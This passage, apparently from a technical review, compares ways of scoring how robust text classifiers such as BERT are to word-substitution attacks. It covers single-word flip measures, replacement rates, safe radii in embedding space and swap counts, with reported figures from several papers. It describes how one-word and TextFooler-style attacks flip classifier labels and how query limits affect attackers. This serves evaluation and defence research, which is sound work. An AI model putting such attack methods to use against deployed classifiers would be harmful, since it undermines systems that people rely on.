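- Even a perfect sample doesn't prove that a text is unflippable. If none of 5,000 versions flips the label, up to about 0.06% of all the versions could still do so (at 95% confidence). In a text with 60 million versions, that is about 36,000.
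- Yang and colleagues don't say whether their sample left out texts that the classifier mislabels without any swaps. BERT's clean accuracy on IMDb is 92.27%, so such texts could account for most of the reviews with a PR of 0.9 or less.

### Flips caused by a single word

Some attackers want one word that works on many texts. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found that many successful attacks by existing methods already change only one word. When BERT classified MR film reviews, this was true of 49.2% of successful attacks by TextFooler and 66.2% of those by CLARE, which can also insert words. The same words also kept turning up. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news.

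Their first measure, κ (kappa), describes a word. It is the share of correctly labelled sentences that the word can flip by replacing one of the existing words, at whichever position works. The second, ρ (rho), describes the classifier. It is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which the word can't flip the sentence from any position. The two are linked by

$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

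where $V$ is the classifier's vocabulary. With two sentences and five words, there are ten pairs. If one word flips both sentences, another flips one of them and the other three flip neither, the average κ is 30% and ρ is 70%.

Xu and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for BERT by trying every word in every position. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for MR. The value of ρ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR. In the vocabulary, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the sentences on AG News and at least 12.4% on MR. For the most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30 in a vocabulary of 30,000, the shares reached 38.7% on AG News and 49.4% on MR.

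A faster method masks one position at a time and uses the network's gradient at that position to estimate the effect of putting each word there. It tests the most promising words first, and then words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label. Each stage ends after a set number of failures in a row, so the method can miss flips and gives only an upper bound on ρ. Its estimates of 91.5% for AG News and 86.4% for MR are slightly above the exact values.

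Xu and colleagues then built an attack that tries only the 50 words with the highest κ and a defence that adds single-word changes to the training data. The table shows BERT's results before and after that training.

| Dataset | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts | Success of the one-word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.5% → 97.4% | 90.1% → 94.1% | 82.7% → 33.7% |
| MR | 86.4% → 99.8% | 77.2% → 83.1% | 93.5% → 61.8% |
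| SST-2 | 74.7% → 90.0% | 76.6% → 80.5% | 82.1% → 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 72.6% → 96.6% | 71.4% → 92.5% | 92.1% → 64.4% |

On average, ρ rose by 14.6 points on training texts but only 8.7 points on test texts, so the test figure is the one to report. Attacks can still succeed often when ρ is high, because an attack needs only one effective word per text. On MR, the attack still flipped the classifier's prediction on 61.8% of the test texts after the defence. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the defence raised ρ on the MR test texts from 72.7% to 79.6%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.4%.

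The main weakness of κ and ρ is that they cover the whole vocabulary and ignore meaning. Replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" counts as a flip, although the classifier should change its label. A perfect classifier would therefore have a ρ below 100%, and a ρ very close to 100% could mean that a classifier overlooks words that should matter. PR with $r=1$ gives similar information for swaps from a candidate list and takes the same effort as checking every single swap.

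### How much of the text an attack replaced

The replacement rate is the percentage of a text's words that an attack replaced. It is useful for describing the altered texts, since ten changed words stand out more in a sentence than in a long review. It is an unreliable score for classifiers because it depends on the attack.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* reports replacement rates of 3.5%, 6.5%, 4.3% and 3.0% for the same BERT classifier of IMDb reviews under four different attacks. The lowest rate comes from BAE-R, which flipped only 54.0% of the reviews, so its average leaves out nearly half of them. The other three attacks flipped almost all the reviews.

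The paper also compares two ways of preparing BERT before training it on labelled reviews. Both teach it to represent a text and an altered copy similarly. One makes the copy by translating the text into another language and back, and the other uses an attack to swap words.

| Attack on IMDb | Success: translation | Success: word swaps | Words replaced: translation | Words replaced: word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
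| Geometry | 93.3% | 84.2% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 87.8% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 87.8% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| BAE-R | 52.0% | 48.0% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

All four attacks succeed less often against the model prepared with word swaps, so that model is more robust by success rate. By replacement rate, it is more robust under TextFooler and PWWS but less robust under Geometry and BAE-R. An evaluator who reports the replacement rate should also report the success rate and name the attack.

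### Distances between word vectors

A robustness score can also measure how far the word vectors can move before the label changes. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* defines the maximal safe radius as the distance from a text to the nearest point with a different label, when only the vectors of chosen words may move. A proven lower bound on this radius covers every replacement word within that distance, so the analyst doesn't need a candidate list. If the bound exceeds the greatest possible distance between vectors, any replacement is safe.

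But most points in this space aren't words. Suppose "good" is at 0 on a line, its only substitute "nice" is at 0.4, and the classifier gives the wrong label only between 0.1 and 0.3. The safe radius is 0.1, which makes the classifier look fragile, but no permitted swap can change the label. Yang and colleagues make the same point about certificates based on word vectors, noting that a model can fail in the continuous space and still be robust to real words. The safe-radius paper also acknowledges that the region it checks contains meaningless texts.

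A short distance between word embeddings does not guarantee a similar meaning. According to the paper, the radius may be a poor guide for GloVe and similar embeddings, especially high-dimensional ones.

Radii are hard to compare between classifiers because each may use its own word vectors. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, increasing the vectors from five numbers per word to 100 reduced the average lower bound for replacing one word from 0.278 to 0.002 of the greatest possible distance. The bounds can also be too far apart to be informative. For one set of IMDb classifiers, the average lower bound was 0.055 and the average upper bound was 0.986. The upper bound is so high partly because a word counts as the full distance when the search finds no successful replacement for it.

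The method is more useful for finding which words a single classifier is sensitive to. For a positive IMDb review, it identified "many" as sensitive, and a search then showed that replacing that word with "worst" flipped the label. The paper also found that recurrent networks were less robust to changes in the first few words of a text, while convolutional networks were not. A minimum swap count doesn't show which positions in a text are vulnerable.

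### What a swap count leaves out

Counting swaps gives each one equal weight, however noticeable it is. Replacing "funny" with "hilarious" counts as one swap, and so does a replacement that any reader would spot as an error. Tomonari and colleagues found that ratings fell as the number of swaps rose, but that pattern may not hold when comparing attacks that choose words differently. In Xu and colleagues' human evaluation, texts from the one-word attack scored 3.39 out of 5 for fluency on AG News and 3.48 on MR, while TextFooler's texts, which often contain several swaps, scored 3.41 and 3.47. The one-word texts kept their original label more often, at 87% against 80% on AG News and 93% against 69% on MR. An evaluator concerned about detection should therefore ask people to rate the altered texts, whatever their swap counts.

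The count also doesn't reflect how many successful versions exist, which affects how hard they are to find. Suppose two texts each have 500 permitted single swaps. In the first text, 300 of them flip the label, and in the second, only one does. Both texts have a minimum of 1, but an attacker trying swaps at random would need about two attempts for the first and 250 for the second.

When an attack needs more swaps, the number of queries required to find it can matter more than the minimum number of swaps. Xu and colleagues' attack tries 50 words in each position, which gives at most 2,150 versions of a 43-word news item, though someone with access to the classifier must first identify the 50 words. Finding the shortest attack on a long review can require trying far more versions. An attacker who has to pay for each query, or who gets blocked after 100 of them, may never find it. To measure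 robustness against such an attacker, the evaluator should report the success rate of the best available attack at several query limits.

### Use of MMWS since 2022

There is little sign that other researchers have adopted MMWS. An undated page on NLPExplorer, an index of language-processing research, lists no citations for the paper by Tomonari and colleagues, though the index may miss citations from other fields or from recent papers. Searches for the measure's name turn up no later paper that uses it, but researchers may report a similar average under another name, as Sun and Ruan do with their bounds. Anyone who publishes an MMWS figure should therefore define it and also report AUA, because readers will have few other MMWS figures to compare it with.

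### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker with at most $k$ swaps fool the classifier? | AUA with a budget of $k$ |
| How often will an accidental change of wording flip the label? | PR, with $r$ set to the size of real edits |
| Which single words flip many texts? | κ for each word, and ρ for the classifier |
| How much did a particular attack alter the texts? | Replacement rate, with the attack's success rate |
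| Is a text safe from every word near the original, without a candidate list? | Lower bound on the safe radius in embedding space |
| How much effort does a successful attack take? | Success rate at several query limits |
| How many swaps does an attacker need on average? | MMWS, or the restricted mean if some texts are unflippable |
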